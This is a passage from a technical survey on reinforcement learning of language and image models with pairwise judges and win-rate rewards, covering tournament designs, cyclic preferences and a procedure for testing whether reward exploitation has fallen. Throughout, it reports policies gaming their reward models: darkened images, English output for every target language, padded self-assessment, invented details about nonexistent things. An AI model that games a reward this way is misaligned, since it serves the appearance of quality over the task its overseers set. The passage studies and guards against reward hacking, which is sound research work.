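| Ring (each response meets two neighbours) | 8 | 16 | Most of the precision of each win rate |
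| Knockout tournament | 7 | 14 | The order of responses eliminated in the same round |
| One call that ranks the whole group | 1 | – | The chance to average out errors over separate verdicts |

Comparing all pairs in a group of G responses takes G(G − 1)/2 calls, which is 120 for a group of 16 and 2,016 for a group of 64. The other pairwise designs need about G calls. The compute required also depends on the length of the calls. With all pairs, the judge reads each response G − 1 times, or seven times in a group of 8, while a single call for the whole group includes each response once.

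A ring gives every response a win rate of 0, 0.5 or 1. If the order around the ring is random, a response's win rate in the ring equals its all-pairs win rate on average, so the design adds no bias, but it does add a lot of noise. For a response near the middle of the group, the standard deviation is about 0.32, while the all-pairs win rates of adjacent ranks differ by only 0.14. The second-best response gets the full reward of 1 unless it sits next to the best one, which happens in two groups out of seven on average.

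In a knockout, a natural reward is the number of rounds a response wins. In a group of eight, the champion gets 3, the runner-up 2, the two losing semi-finalists 1 each and the rest 0. A knockout needs fewer comparisons than all pairs, but it also changes the weights. The champion receives 61 per cent of the group's positive weight, compared with 44 per cent for the top response under all pairs, so training reinforces an exploit more strongly if the judge favours it. With a random draw, the two best responses meet in the first round one time in seven, and the loser gets 0. Errors also accumulate over the rounds. If the judge picks the better response 80 per cent of the time, the best response wins all three rounds only 51 per cent of the time.

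Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, studied five tournament designs for agents that plan trips and write research reports. Their judge sees each pair of responses in both orders and scores both responses each time, and the response with the higher total wins. In the shared-reference design, the reference, or anchor, is a response made by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. They found that comparing every other response with the anchor shows how far each one beats it but blurs small differences between them. Their preferred design uses these comparisons to seed a knockout, so that the strongest response meets the weakest first. For eight responses, the seeding and the knockout take 7 comparisons each, for a total of 14, half the 28 needed to compare all pairs.

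Zhang and colleagues report that the seeded knockout estimates advantages almost as accurately as comparing all pairs. They measured accuracy against the all-pairs ranking, so the result shows that fewer comparisons can reproduce the judge's order, but not whether that order is right.

### Pref-GRPO and the drift to dark images

The most useful experiments on win rates come from image generation. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev, an open text-to-image model, with a version of GRPO adapted to such models. They first used reward models that score one image at a time. With one, UnifiedReward, the score rose throughout training while the images became unnaturally dark. With another, HPSv2, the colours became oversaturated, and image quality began to collapse around step 160. Adding a score from CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its text, reduced the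 problem but did not remove it.

Wang, Li and colleagues blame what they call an illusory advantage. Images made from the same prompt often look alike, so the reward model gives them almost the same score, and GRPO's rescaling magnifies the small differences. If the differences come from a bias in the reward model, such as a slight preference for dark images, the policy learns the bias. HPSv2's scores were more tightly clustered than UnifiedReward's, and the run trained on HPSv2 failed sooner, as expected if this explanation is right.

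Their method, Pref-GRPO, samples eight images per prompt and has a judge called UnifiedReward-Think compare them in pairs. Each image's reward is its win rate against the other seven, and the advantages are the z-scores of these win rates. The table compares this method with training on scores. UniGenBench, the team's own benchmark, uses Gemini-2.5-Pro to check whether images made from 600 prompts meet specific requirements. GenEval is an older benchmark for similar skills. The last two columns give the average UnifiedReward score and the average rating from a separate model of visual appeal.

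| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | UnifiedReward | Visual appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 3.04 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 score | 58.77 | 59.31 | 3.09 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward score | 63.62 | 67.28 | 3.14 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward score, converted to win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 3.20 | 6.35 |
| Pairwise judge (Pref-GRPO) | 69.46 | 70.53 | 3.26 | 6.52 |

Pref-GRPO beat training on the UnifiedReward score by 5.84 points on UniGenBench. The gains were largest for rendering text (from 34.44 to 47.13) and logical reasoning (from 32.05 to 44.09). The benchmark's automatic evaluator is reasonably reliable, agreeing with the majority of five human annotators on 83 per cent of 400 test cases.

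The extra judging took a manageable amount of time. In a timing test with four prompts per step and eight images per prompt, scoring the images separately took 32 requests and 3 seconds, while comparing them in pairs took 112 requests and 7 seconds. With 16 images per prompt, pairwise comparison raised the requests from 64 to 480 and the time from 5 to 22 seconds. The time grew less than the number of requests because the server handled many of them in parallel. The counts equal one request per pair, so the judge saw each pair in only one order.

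Wang, Li and colleagues also reversed 10 per cent of the judge's verdicts at random, which lowered the UniGenBench score only from 69.46 to 67.92. This test measures tolerance of random noise. It doesn't measure resistance to exploitation, because exploitation depends on consistent errors, such as a preference for dark images.

### Does spreading the rewards help?

Win rates spread the rewards across the range from 0 to 1, which increases the standard deviation within the group. Wang, Li and colleagues give this as one reason for using win rates, but Pref-GRPO still divides by that standard deviation, so the extra spread cancels out.

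Suppose four images score 3.01, 3.02, 3.03 and 3.04. Their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, with a standard deviation 33 times as large as that of the scores. But the scores and the win rates have the same z-scores, −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so the policy receives exactly the same update. In the paper's derivation, the gradient grows as the standard deviation shrinks, but the differences between scores are held fixed. When a group's scores move closer together, those differences shrink at the same rate as the standard deviation.

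Win rates can also create an illusory advantage. If eight images are equally good and the judge picks each winner at random, the win rates typically have a standard deviation of about 0.19, compared with 0.33 for a judge with perfectly consistent verdicts. The smaller spread is a sign that the verdicts are unreliable, but z-scoring gives both groups the same spread, so the random verdicts produce advantages as large as the consistent ones. Subtracting only the mean would keep the difference. Judging each pair in both orders and counting disagreements as ties would widen it, because the random judge's standard deviation would fall to about 0.13.

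If the judge can output a probability for each verdict, a team can score each response by its average probability of winning instead of its number of wins. This score works like a soft rank.

Win rates limit an outlier's advantage, as ranks do, so changing the spacing between rewards can still help even though changing their overall spread can't. If very dark images were outliers early in training, converting rewards to win rates would slow the rate at which such images became common.

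The experiment in the fourth row of the table tests the effect of converting scores to win rates, without a pairwise judge. Wang, Li and colleagues scored each image with UnifiedReward, compared the scores in pairs and trained on the resulting win rates. The reward model and its ranking of the images stayed the same, so this is a rank transform like GOPO's. They report much weaker drift toward dark images than when training on the scores themselves, and conclude that the relative objective is the main source of stability.

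The run trained on win rates ended with a higher average UnifiedReward score (3.20) than the run trained on the score itself (3.14), so the conversion did not simply hold the score down. But the only evidence for less drift is sample images. The benchmark results don't reflect the drift, since the run with the dark images beat the starting model in every column of the table. A plot of average brightness over training, with several runs per reward, would be a better test.

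Most of Pref-GRPO's benchmark gains came from the pairwise judge. On UniGenBench, converting scores to win rates added 0.70 points, and replacing the converted scores with the pairwise judge added another 5.14. On GenEval, the two steps added 0.85 and 2.40 points. A team with only a scalar reward model can try the conversion without any extra judging, but should not expect the improvement Pref-GRPO got from changing the judge.

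### Ranking a whole group of translations

*GRRM* replaces separate pairwise judgments with a single call to a judge, a fine-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B. The judge reads the source text and all the candidate translations, writes a comparison, ranks the candidates and gives each a score consistent with the ranking. GRPO uses these scores as rewards.

The paper first tested whether existing models rank translations better when they see the whole group. Gemini-2.5-Pro ordered 56 per cent of pairs correctly when it scored each translation separately and 70 per cent when it ranked them together. DeepSeek-R1-0528 improved from 52 to 68 per cent. Only the format changed, so this is good evidence that comparison helps a judge.

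The test probably overstates the benefit for training, because it counts a tie as an error whenever one translation is better. Models that score translations separately often give several of them the top score. In GRPO, two responses with the same score get the same advantage, which loses information but does less harm than ranking them in the wrong order.

In the training runs, the policy was another copy of Qwen2.5-7B, first fine-tuned on translation examples. The table gives average scores out of 100 from gpt-oss-120b, an outside judge. The last column covers seven European target languages.

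| Training reward | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven others |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 85.5 | 76.8 | 65.7 |
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 88.9 | 77.0 | 64.9 |
| Generative judge, separate scores | 89.0 | 45.5 | 8.2 |
| BLEURT (compares with a human translation) | 88.2 | 85.5 | 82.0 |
| GRRM | 89.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 |

With the generative judge that scored translations separately, the policy learned to answer in English whatever the target language. It could still earn high rewards because the judge did not heavily penalize the wrong language. The Chinese-to-English column does not show the problem, since English is the correct output there. The paper also describes the policy trained with the Bradley-Terry model as prone to English output, although its scores stayed close to the starting model's.

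A judge can easily spot this exploit when comparing a German translation with an English one, but it would have no such contrast if every candidate were in English. *GRRM* acknowledges a related weakness, that the best translation in a uniformly poor group still gets a high relative score, and suggests adding an absolute quality check. For this exploit, a program that detects the output language would be enough.

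The two generative judges differed in their training labels as well as their format. Gemini-2.5-Pro labelled the data for both, but it scored translations separately for one judge and ranked them as a group for the other, GRRM. Since Gemini is more accurate when it ranks groups, GRRM probably learned from better labels. BLEURT's results also show that rewarding each translation separately does not always lead to this exploit.

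GRRM was trained on groups of two to four candidates and is limited to group sizes close to that. A team that wants to rank 8 or 16 responses in one call should first check the judge's accuracy at that size. GRRM is also slower than a scalar reward model because it writes out the comparison, but it is faster than a generative judge that writes a separate analysis of each candidate.

### A random group member as the reference

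*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the shared-reference design for creative writing in Chinese. Its algorithm, Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), picks one response from the current group at random, and a pairwise judge compares the others with it. A response that beats the reference gets an advantage of 1, and the rest get −1. BRPO does not divide these advantages by a standard deviation.

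An exploit that beats the reference therefore gets the same advantage as any other winner. But the results depend heavily on which response is drawn as the reference. If it happens to be the best in the group, every other response gets −1, however good it is. These errors balance out over many draws, but they make individual updates noisy.

To limit this, Jia and colleagues drop prompts where nearly all the verdicts go the same way, which for a group of 16 means the rewards sum to at least 10 or at most −10. If the judge were perfectly consistent and the reference itself counted as −1, this rule would discard 7 out of 16 groups. That wastes many generated responses, although using a reference saves judge calls.

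A good response from an earlier step was considered as the reference for BRPO, but it soon became too weak a standard as the policy improved. PAR relies on the policy improving past its reference to make the reward level off, whereas the incentive in BRPO never fades.

Jia and colleagues compared pairwise BRPO with GRPO using a scalar reward model, starting from Qwen3-32B-Base. The scalar run soon produced gibberish. On their own test set, BRPO scored 3.84 and the scalar run 2.83, as graded by a separate reward model that agreed well with human ratings. The scalar run's responses were also longer, with an average length of 1,872 against 1,292 for BRPO. They contained far more text explaining how well they met the user's request, which is a known exploit in writing tasks. This text averaged 417 in the scalar run, 58 in the BRPO run and 125 in the team's supervised model.

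The difference was smaller when both runs started from that supervised model. BRPO scored 3.93 and the scalar run 3.69. In a human comparison of 166 cases, BRPO won 28, lost 18 and tied 120. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven nearly one time in five.

On pairs of creative texts, the pairwise judge chose the preferred text 57.5 per cent of the time, compared with 64.7 per cent for the scalar model, so greater accuracy on standard tests can't explain BRPO's better results. The two runs differed in the type of judge, its training data and the formula for the advantages. Fixed advantages of 1 and −1 may have helped as much as the comparisons did. A run that used the scalar model's scores to decide which responses beat the random reference would separate these explanations.

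### Is it the comparison or the judge?

Many claims for pairwise judging, including ArenaRL's, rest on experiments that changed both the judge and the form of the reward. ArenaRL reports that as an agent improves, a judge that scores responses separately puts them all in a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9. Repeated scores for the same response varied about as much as scores for different responses. ArenaRL's pairwise tournament outperformed GRPO on travel planning, research and writing. But the paper says the usual scoring judge is given only the final answer, while its pairwise judge is also given the agent's reasoning and tool calls. That extra information could account for part of the gain.

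A team can also reduce noise without comparisons, by averaging repeated scores. Comparing every pair in a group of eight takes 28 judge calls. The same number of calls would allow three or four scores per response, and their average would have roughly half the random error of a single score. Averaging would not remove the judge's biases, but a pairwise judge has biases too.

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test of comparison in text because it used the same judge model in every run. It trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write long research reports, with eight responses per prompt, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged the responses against written criteria. The table gives scores out of 100 on Deep Research Bench, a benchmark of research tasks. Dr. GRPO is the GRPO variant by Liu and colleagues that does not divide by the group's standard deviation, and GDPO is a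 variant for rewards with several components.

| Training reward | Step 600 | Step 1,100 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 32.1 | 32.1 |
| One overall score, GRPO | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| One overall score, Dr. GRPO | 36.0 | 37.4 |
| Score for each criterion, GRPO | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| Score for each criterion, GDPO | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Win rate over all pairs, GRPO | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Best of ten tournament designs, GRPO | 52.3 | 55.1 |

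With GRPO, training on win rates worked clearly better than training on scores from the same judge. The run trained on a single overall score had lost all its gains by the end, while the win-rate run kept improving. With Dr. GRPO, training on the overall score led to slower progress but no decline. This fits the idea that dividing by the standard deviation amplifies noise when the scores are nearly equal, although each result comes from a single run.

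GDPO used separate scores instead of comparisons and performed as well as the method that used win rates over all pairs. Results with this judge could therefore be improved either by having it compare responses or by handling its scores for each criterion better.

The tournaments look better than comparing all pairs partly because Yang and colleagues tried ten of them. One design ran repeated knockouts between pairs of responses. At step 600, it scored 52.3 with three repeats and 46.3 with four, but at step 1,100 it scored 47.8 with three and 55.0 with four. More repeats should not make the ranking worse, so differences of several points between runs are probably noise. The average over all ten designs was 47.1 at step 600 and 51.8 at step 1,100, only about one point above all pairs. Running three knockouts does take fewer judge calls than comparing all pairs, 21 instead of 28.

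None of this shows that comparisons reduced exploitation, because the same model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was both the training judge and the evaluator. If the policy learned to write reports that this model overrates, the benchmark score would rise too.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the opposite experiment, keeping the comparison design and changing the judge. They trained two pairwise judges from the same 7-billion-parameter model. One was trained only to match human preference labels. The other was also rewarded when its written critique made the same main points as a human critique. They then used each judge to train a policy for 100 steps of GRPO, with the same tournament method for converting verdicts into rewards. On a set of difficult prompts, four outside judges preferred the policy from the critique-trained judge 52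 per cent of the time and the other policy 39 per cent, with the rest tied. The preferred policy also wrote shorter responses, so a preference for longer responses doesn't explain its lead.

The critique-trained judge was only about two percentage points more accurate on average over seven benchmarks, so a small difference on standard tests can evidently go with a large difference in training. Sometimes the more accurate judge is the worse one to train with. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found this for creative writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They used online DPO, which samples two responses from the current policy and trains it to favour the one the judge prefers. Some judges wrote out reasoning before the verdict, while others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on human-written stories at every size, but in seven of eight matched settings,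 the policies trained with verdict-only judges reached a higher peak rating from a larger reference judge.

That ranking may depend on the reference judge, which also gave verdicts without reasoning. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the stories by policies from the verdict-only judges 42 times, close to an even split.

Their results still show that pairwise judging can fail in the same way as scoring. In one run, a policy was trained with a reasoning judge of the same size, 4 billion parameters. The policy's rating from the reference judge rose to 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. A policy trained with the original judge, which had not yet learned from any preference data, was rated 542 at the same step. The verdict-only judge of the same size produced a better-rated policy, but at its peak, 94 per cent of that policy's stories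 began with the same line.

With a 4-billion-parameter policy and verdict-only judges, increasing the judge's size from 4 to 14 billion parameters raised the peak rating from 1,488 to 1,719 (on a different scale from the ratings above). Accuracy on a fixed test set was a poor guide to which judge to use. A partly trained reasoning judge with 79.2 per cent accuracy produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3 per cent. It therefore makes sense to choose between judges by running a short training trial with each and having a different model, or people, assess the results.

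## What a response learns when its reward depends on its rivals

Ranks and within-group win rates measure only how a response compares with others from the same policy. Training changes the policy and therefore the rivals, so the same response can get a high reward early in a run and a low one later.

### A flat average over a rising raw score

Win rates within a group always average 1/2, and their spread is also fixed if the judge is consistent and there are no ties. Plotting the mean or the spread therefore doesn't show whether the policy is improving.

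Suppose a policy produces three kinds of reply: plain honest ones, good honest ones and exploits. Their raw scores are 1, 2 and 6, but human raters would give them 5, 6 and 2 out of 10. Each reply's reward is its expected win rate under the raw scores, with a tie counted as half a win. In each round, training multiplies each kind's share by exp(4 × its win rate), then rescales the shares to sum to 1.

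| Round | Plain | Good | Exploit | Average win rate | Average raw score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 38.0% | 2.0% | 0.50 | 1.48 | 5.32 |
| 1 | 16.6% | 74.7% | 8.7% | 0.50 | 2.18 | 5.48 |
| 2 | 2.2% | 60.4% | 37.5% | 0.50 | 3.48 | 4.48 |
| 3 | 0.2% | 18.5% | 81.3% | 0.50 | 5.25 | 2.75 |
| 4 | 0.0% | 3.0% | 97.0% | 0.50 | 5.88 | 2.12 |

The raw score rises in every round because the update gives more weight to higher-scored replies. The human rating improves once and then collapses, while the average reward stays at 0.50.

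The good honest replies win 79 per cent of their comparisons at the start, when most rivals are plain. By round 2 they win only 32 per cent, so training now makes them rarer, although neither the replies nor their scores have changed.

The average reward can change if a method counts ties differently. Zhu and colleagues' Group Preference Reward Shaping gives both responses a full win when they tie. In a group of four, its average reward is 0.625 without ties and 1 when all four scores are equal. A rising average would therefore mean that more responses have the same score, possibly because the policy is repeating itself.

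### A response's effect on its groupmates

Subtracting the average reward of the other responses normally reduces noise without changing the direction of the expected update. This holds when each reward depends only on its own response, because the other rewards are then unrelated to it. Win rates break this condition, since a strong response lowers the win rates of its groupmates. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, work out what happens instead. Their result uses two quantities for a response y:

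- own(y) is the reward that y can expect when the policy generates the rest of the group.
- ext(y) is the total reward that its G − 1 groupmates can expect when y is in the group.

The leave-one-out advantage is a response's reward minus the average reward of the others, so its expected value is:

expected advantage of y = own(y) − ext(y) / (G − 1)

Mean-centring multiplies this by (G − 1)/G. An update would have to add ext(y) in full to raise the group's average reward, but group-relative training subtracts a fraction of it. Training therefore favours responses that lower their groupmates' rewards, which is why Gao, Shi and colleagues describe it as a zero-sum tournament.

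For win rates, the rewards in a group sum to G/2, so ext(y) = G/2 − own(y). Substituting this gives:

expected advantage of y = G/(G − 1) × own(y) − a constant

The constant has no effect on the expected update. The factor G/(G − 1) multiplies the comparison by 8/7 in a group of eight and by 2 in a group of two. But own(y) + ext(y) equals G/2 for every response y, so no update can raise the group's average reward.

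If win rates are the only reward, the amplification acts like a larger learning rate, and mean-centring cancels it, leaving the win rate minus 1/2. Gao, Shi and colleagues therefore classify the win rates in Pref-GRPO, the image-generation method, as harmless on their own. The amplification matters when a team adds a reward that depends on each response alone, such as a length penalty. In a group of eight, the win rate then has 14 per cent more weight relative to the penalty than the coefficients specify, and in a group of two it has twice as much.

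A diversity bonus, which a team might add when its policy starts opening every story with the same line, has the opposite problem. A response that differs from the others in its group also raises their bonuses, and the group-relative advantage subtracts part of that gain. Compared with the gradient of the group's average reward, a bonus based on pairwise differences keeps only (G − 2)/(2(G − 1)) of its weight, which is 3/7 in a group of eight and zero in a group of two. For a group of eight, multiplying the bonus's coefficient by 7/3 corrects this if the main reward is an ordinary score. If the main reward is a win rate, the multiplier should be 8/3 to match the amplified win-rate comparison.

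Gao, Shi and colleagues propose a general correction, Team-GRPO, which credits each response with its effect on the group's average reward. It does not work for win rates, because removing a response and recomputing the win rates leaves the average at 1/2. Every response would therefore get an advantage of zero, and the policy would learn nothing.

Their training experiments used rewards for diversity and for matching a target distribution, but none used win rates. On GlobalOpinionQA, which records how people in different countries answered survey questions, the target was each country's distribution of answers. With two samples per question, GRPO made the model collapse onto the most popular answer, which raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49, while Team-GRPO lowered it to 0.08. For rewards with a fixed sum, as win rates have, they checked the formula only by exact calculation on small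 sets of answers.

The formula follows from the definition of the advantage, so it doesn't depend on those experiments. But it leaves out division by the group's standard deviation. When the judge is consistent and there are no ties, the standard deviation is the same in every group, so dividing by it just rescales all the advantages by the same factor. Noisy verdicts make the standard deviation vary between groups, and the formula no longer describes the update exactly.

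### When preferences run in a circle

A scalar reward model always puts responses in a single order, but a pairwise judge may not. As *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) points out, pooled preferences can be cyclic even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose three annotators rank the same three responses, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A judge trained on their choices could learn this cycle.

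In a stronger version, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.9. The policy currently produces A half the time, B 30 per cent of the time and C 20 per cent. The expected win rate of A is:

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.54

The same calculation gives win rates of 0.38 for B and 0.58 for C. The average win rate, weighted by how often the policy produces each response, must be 0.5. C has the highest win rate because it usually beats A, the most common response, so the policy moves toward C. A's probability also rises slightly at first, while B's falls.

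The movement toward C doesn't last. As B becomes rarer, A wins less often and its share starts to fall. Once A falls below a third of the responses, B has the highest win rate. After C has risen and fallen back below a third, A has the highest win rate. If training uses the multiplicative update from the earlier table in very small steps, the product of the three shares stays at 0.03 and the policy moves in a closed loop. A peaks at about 52 per cent, then C and then B peak at the same level.

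These updates can't be climbing any fixed objective, because it would have to rise all the way round the loop and still end at its starting value. Gao, Shi and colleagues prove more generally that group-relative updates on pairwise rewards can have a rotational part, which is not the gradient of any function of the policy. This part disappears if every winning margin is the difference between two fixed scores, and training then raises the average score.

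In this example, the judge slightly prefers each new policy to the one before it, even though the policies cycle back to where they started. A team that compares each checkpoint only with the previous one could therefore report a win every time without any overall improvement.

*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that this behaviour is common in zero-sum games. For a broad family of learning rules in continuous time, and games with an equilibrium that uses every option, almost every run returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. With the larger steps of real training, the multiplicative update widens the swings in the example. A KL penalty counteracts this by pulling the policy back toward the starting model.

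A team that already compares all pairs can check for cycles using the results it has. A group of eight responses contains 56 sets of three. A judge with a consistent order would produce no cycles. A judge that picks winners at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of the sets, or 14 on average, so a count near 14 suggests noise. Real cycles should reappear in the same direction when the judge repeats the comparisons.

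### The case for competition

Cyclic preferences are also the main argument for training on win rates. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proposes Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), which samples several behaviours from the current policy and rewards each with the share of comparisons it wins. SPO aims for a minimax winner, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time on average. With A, B and C above, the minimax winner produces each a third of the time, so any rival wins exactly half its comparisons.

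A reward model can miss this kind of solution. In one of their examples, *a* beats *b* 70 per cent of the time, *b* always beats *c*, and *c* always beats *a*. The minimax winner produces *a* and *b* 5/12 of the time each, and *c* 1/6 of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair would score *b* highest, *c* second and *a* lowest. A policy that started with equal probabilities and was trained on those scores would produce *a* least often, although the minimax winner produces it as often as *b*.

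In their main theorem, Swamy and colleagues prove that if a no-regret learning rule trains a policy on win rates against itself, the average of all the policies produced during training approaches a minimax winner. A no-regret rule is one that, over many rounds, does almost as well as the best single choice in hindsight.

This is because a policy wins half its comparisons with itself, so its average reward is 1/2 in every round. If the rule has no regret, no fixed alternative can have averaged much more than 1/2 against the same sequence of policies. That average is also the alternative's win rate against a mixture of those policies, so no alternative wins much more than half its comparisons with the mixture. The method doesn't need to train a separate opponent, because two copies that start identical would receive the same updates and stay identical.

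The proof makes several assumptions that language model training meets only in part:

- Reversing the order of two responses must exactly reverse the judge's preference. Judging both orders and averaging the verdicts achieves this.
- Any mixture of two available policies must also be available. A team can mix two models by choosing at random which one answers, but averaging their weights does something different.
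- The learning rule must have no regret. Swamy and colleagues show this for a version that stores a separate set of probabilities for every history, and treat PPO as an approximation to it.
- The basic theorem assumes exact win rates in each round. They extend it to sampled comparisons for a finite set of policies.

The guarantee is also weak at the scale of a language model. For responses of 500 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the bound guarantees that no rival wins more than 52.5 per cent of comparisons only after about 18 billion updates. The bound covers the worst case, and real training may converge much faster. Swamy and colleagues prove that if one policy clearly beats all the others, the error after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/T instead of 1/√T.

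Another difficulty is that the theorem describes an average of policies, while a team normally releases a single checkpoint. In the cyclic example, the average over a full loop is the minimax winner, but the current policy never reaches it. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) calls averaging prohibitive for language models because it requires storing and running every past policy. The practical version of SPO returns the policy that does best on validation data, and the theorem doesn't cover that policy.

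Other learning rules can make the final policy converge. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves this for optimistic multiplicative weights when some equilibrium gives every response positive probability. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves it for a stabilised form of self-play and applies a practical version to language models. Ordinary GRPO on win rates uses neither rule, so these guarantees don't apply to it.

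Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on small choice problems and simulated robots, but not on language models. With three groups of simulated raters whose combined preferences were cyclic, SPO found the minimax winner almost exactly, while a policy trained on a learned reward model settled on a single option. When they randomly reversed some preferences, SPO did about as well as the reward model approach on some tasks and noticeably worse on others. They had expected SPO to be less robust to this noise, because a reward model averages it out across many comparisons.

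None of this protects against a judge's consistent errors, because the judge's preferences define the minimax winner. If the judge prefers an exploit to every honest response, the minimax winner always produces the exploit, and faster convergence only brings the policy to it sooner. Ranks computed from a scalar reward model have the same problem, because the minimax winner then always produces the highest-scoring response.

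A separate method with nearly the same name applied the idea to language models. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) trained Mistral-7B in several iterations with PairRM, a small pairwise model, as the judge. PairRM preferred each new iteration to the one before. Performance on standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning improved at first, then declined after the first or second iteration. DPO and IPO, two other ways of training on preferences, showed the same decline, so the problem was not specific to this method. The paper suggests that training on preferences may have reduced the model's general ability. The benchmarks don't measure the quality of open-ended replies, so the decline is not direct evidence of exploitation, but it did not show up in PairRM's judgments.

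## Testing whether exploitation has fallen or only the curve has flattened

A policy can still be exploiting the reward model when its reward curve is flat. To check, a team has to train a second policy on the raw score as a control and compare the two on measures that the transform can't flatten.

### The test in order

1. Before training, choose an outside judge, a fixed set of held-out prompts and the result that would count as success.
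2. Train the control on the raw score until its outside score has clearly fallen, saving checkpoints along the way.
3. Train the transformed run with the same reward model, prompts, group size and learning-rate schedule. Continue until it has moved at least as far from the starting model as the control had when its quality fell.
4. At every checkpoint of both runs, log the raw score, the KL divergence from the starting model, the length of responses and the frequency of known exploits.
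5. Have the outside judge score the checkpoints. If it compares responses in pairs, show it each pair in both orders.
6. Repeat both runs with at least three training seeds.
7. Plot the outside score against KL divergence and against the raw score, as well as against training steps.

If the control's quality never falls, as with Qwen3-4B-Base in the GRPO runs by Fu and colleagues, the comparison can't show that the transform prevents a decline. A longer run, a smaller KL coefficient or a weaker reward model may produce a decline in the control.

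The judge should have a different base model from the reward model and be trained on different preference data, so that the two are less likely to share errors. Whether the judge shares a model family with the policy matters less. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found that reward models overrate responses from their own model family by about 0.1 standard deviations. If judges have the same bias, it largely cancels out when the two policies being compared start from the same model.

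Rating each criterion separately can reveal a problem before the overall score does. In the counselling run that Baldo and colleagues trained on the raw score, the overall rating fell by 0.30 between the best checkpoint and the last quarter of training, while the rating for natural, unformulaic replies fell by 0.77.

More test prompts reduce the sampling error of a win rate, but they don't measure how much the result would vary if the team trained again with a different seed. Training each method with three seeds gives a simple check. If the transform made no difference, all three transformed runs would beat all three controls by chance 1 time in 20.

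### Measuring distance, length and exploits

KL divergence is measured by sampling responses from the current policy, adding up the differences between each response's token log probabilities under the policy and under the starting model, and averaging these sums over responses. Some training logs report the average per token instead, which makes the distance look much smaller.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model with GRPO. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent, while the logged KL divergence rose only from 0.001 to 0.007. If the logged figure is per token, the divergence over a 500-token response was already about 3.6 nats. A low logged KL is therefore not evidence of safety unless its unit is known.

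Responses can get longer or shorter. In one set of runs by Wang, Du and colleagues, average length grew from 218 to 847 tokens. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), a study of sycophancy, describes a GRPO run that collapsed into very short responses as its KL divergence climbed. Imposing a minimum length stabilised the run.

Known exploits are easy to count on held-out prompts, and the count should include the model's reasoning if it writes any. In the creative writing run by Baldo and colleagues, the share of reasoning traces that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1 to 59 per cent, although the reward model doesn't explicitly score the reasoning. To find new exploits, Baldo and colleagues gave a language model 32 responses at a time, with their scores and the signs of their advantages, and asked which undesirable patterns the reward model seemed to favour. A team should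 repeat this search on the run that uses the transform, because the transform might suppress every exploit on the original list while one that isn't on the list spreads.

Counting how often a pattern appears doesn't show how much it raises the score. A team can measure this by removing the pattern and scoring the response again. Wang, Du and colleagues did this with rewrites that each delete one feature and leave the rest of the text unchanged. Under one reward model, deleting the formatting removed 35 per cent of the score gain that came without a matching gain in true quality, but under another it removed at most 4 per cent.

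*Reward Under Attack* (2026) rephrased whole solutions instead. GRPO had raised the average score that a process reward model, which scores the steps of a mathematical solution, gave from 0.25 to 0.64. Rephrasing the solutions without changing the mathematics lowered the average to 0.47, so about 43 per cent of the gain had come from style. The rest of the gain survived rephrasing but isn't necessarily real improvement, since a wrong solution is still wrong after it is rephrased.

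Some exploits hardly appear on ordinary prompts. Wang, Du and colleagues therefore asked their trained policies questions about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist. Policies trained with one reward model invented details in 97 to 100 per cent of cases, up from 83 to 95 per cent before training. Policies trained with a different reward model learned to avoid answering, and left 67 or 98 per cent of plain factual questions unanswered, depending on the base model, up from 10 and 21 per cent.

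### Why comparison at equal steps misleads

Transforms such as GOPO and squashing change the size of the updates, so two policies can be at different distances from the starting policy after the same number of steps. The one that has moved less may look safer only because it hasn't yet reached the point where quality falls.

The next table uses invented numbers to compare a control with two transformed runs, A and B. Each win rate is measured against the starting model.

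| Step | Control: KL | Control: win rate | Run A: KL | Run A: win rate | Run B: KL | Run B: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 64% | 2 | 58% | 2 | 59% |
| 200 | 8 | 70% | 4 | 64% | 4 | 66% |
| 300 | 16 | 66% | 8 | 70% | 8 | 74% |
| 400 | 32 | 52% | 16 | 66% | 16 | 75% |

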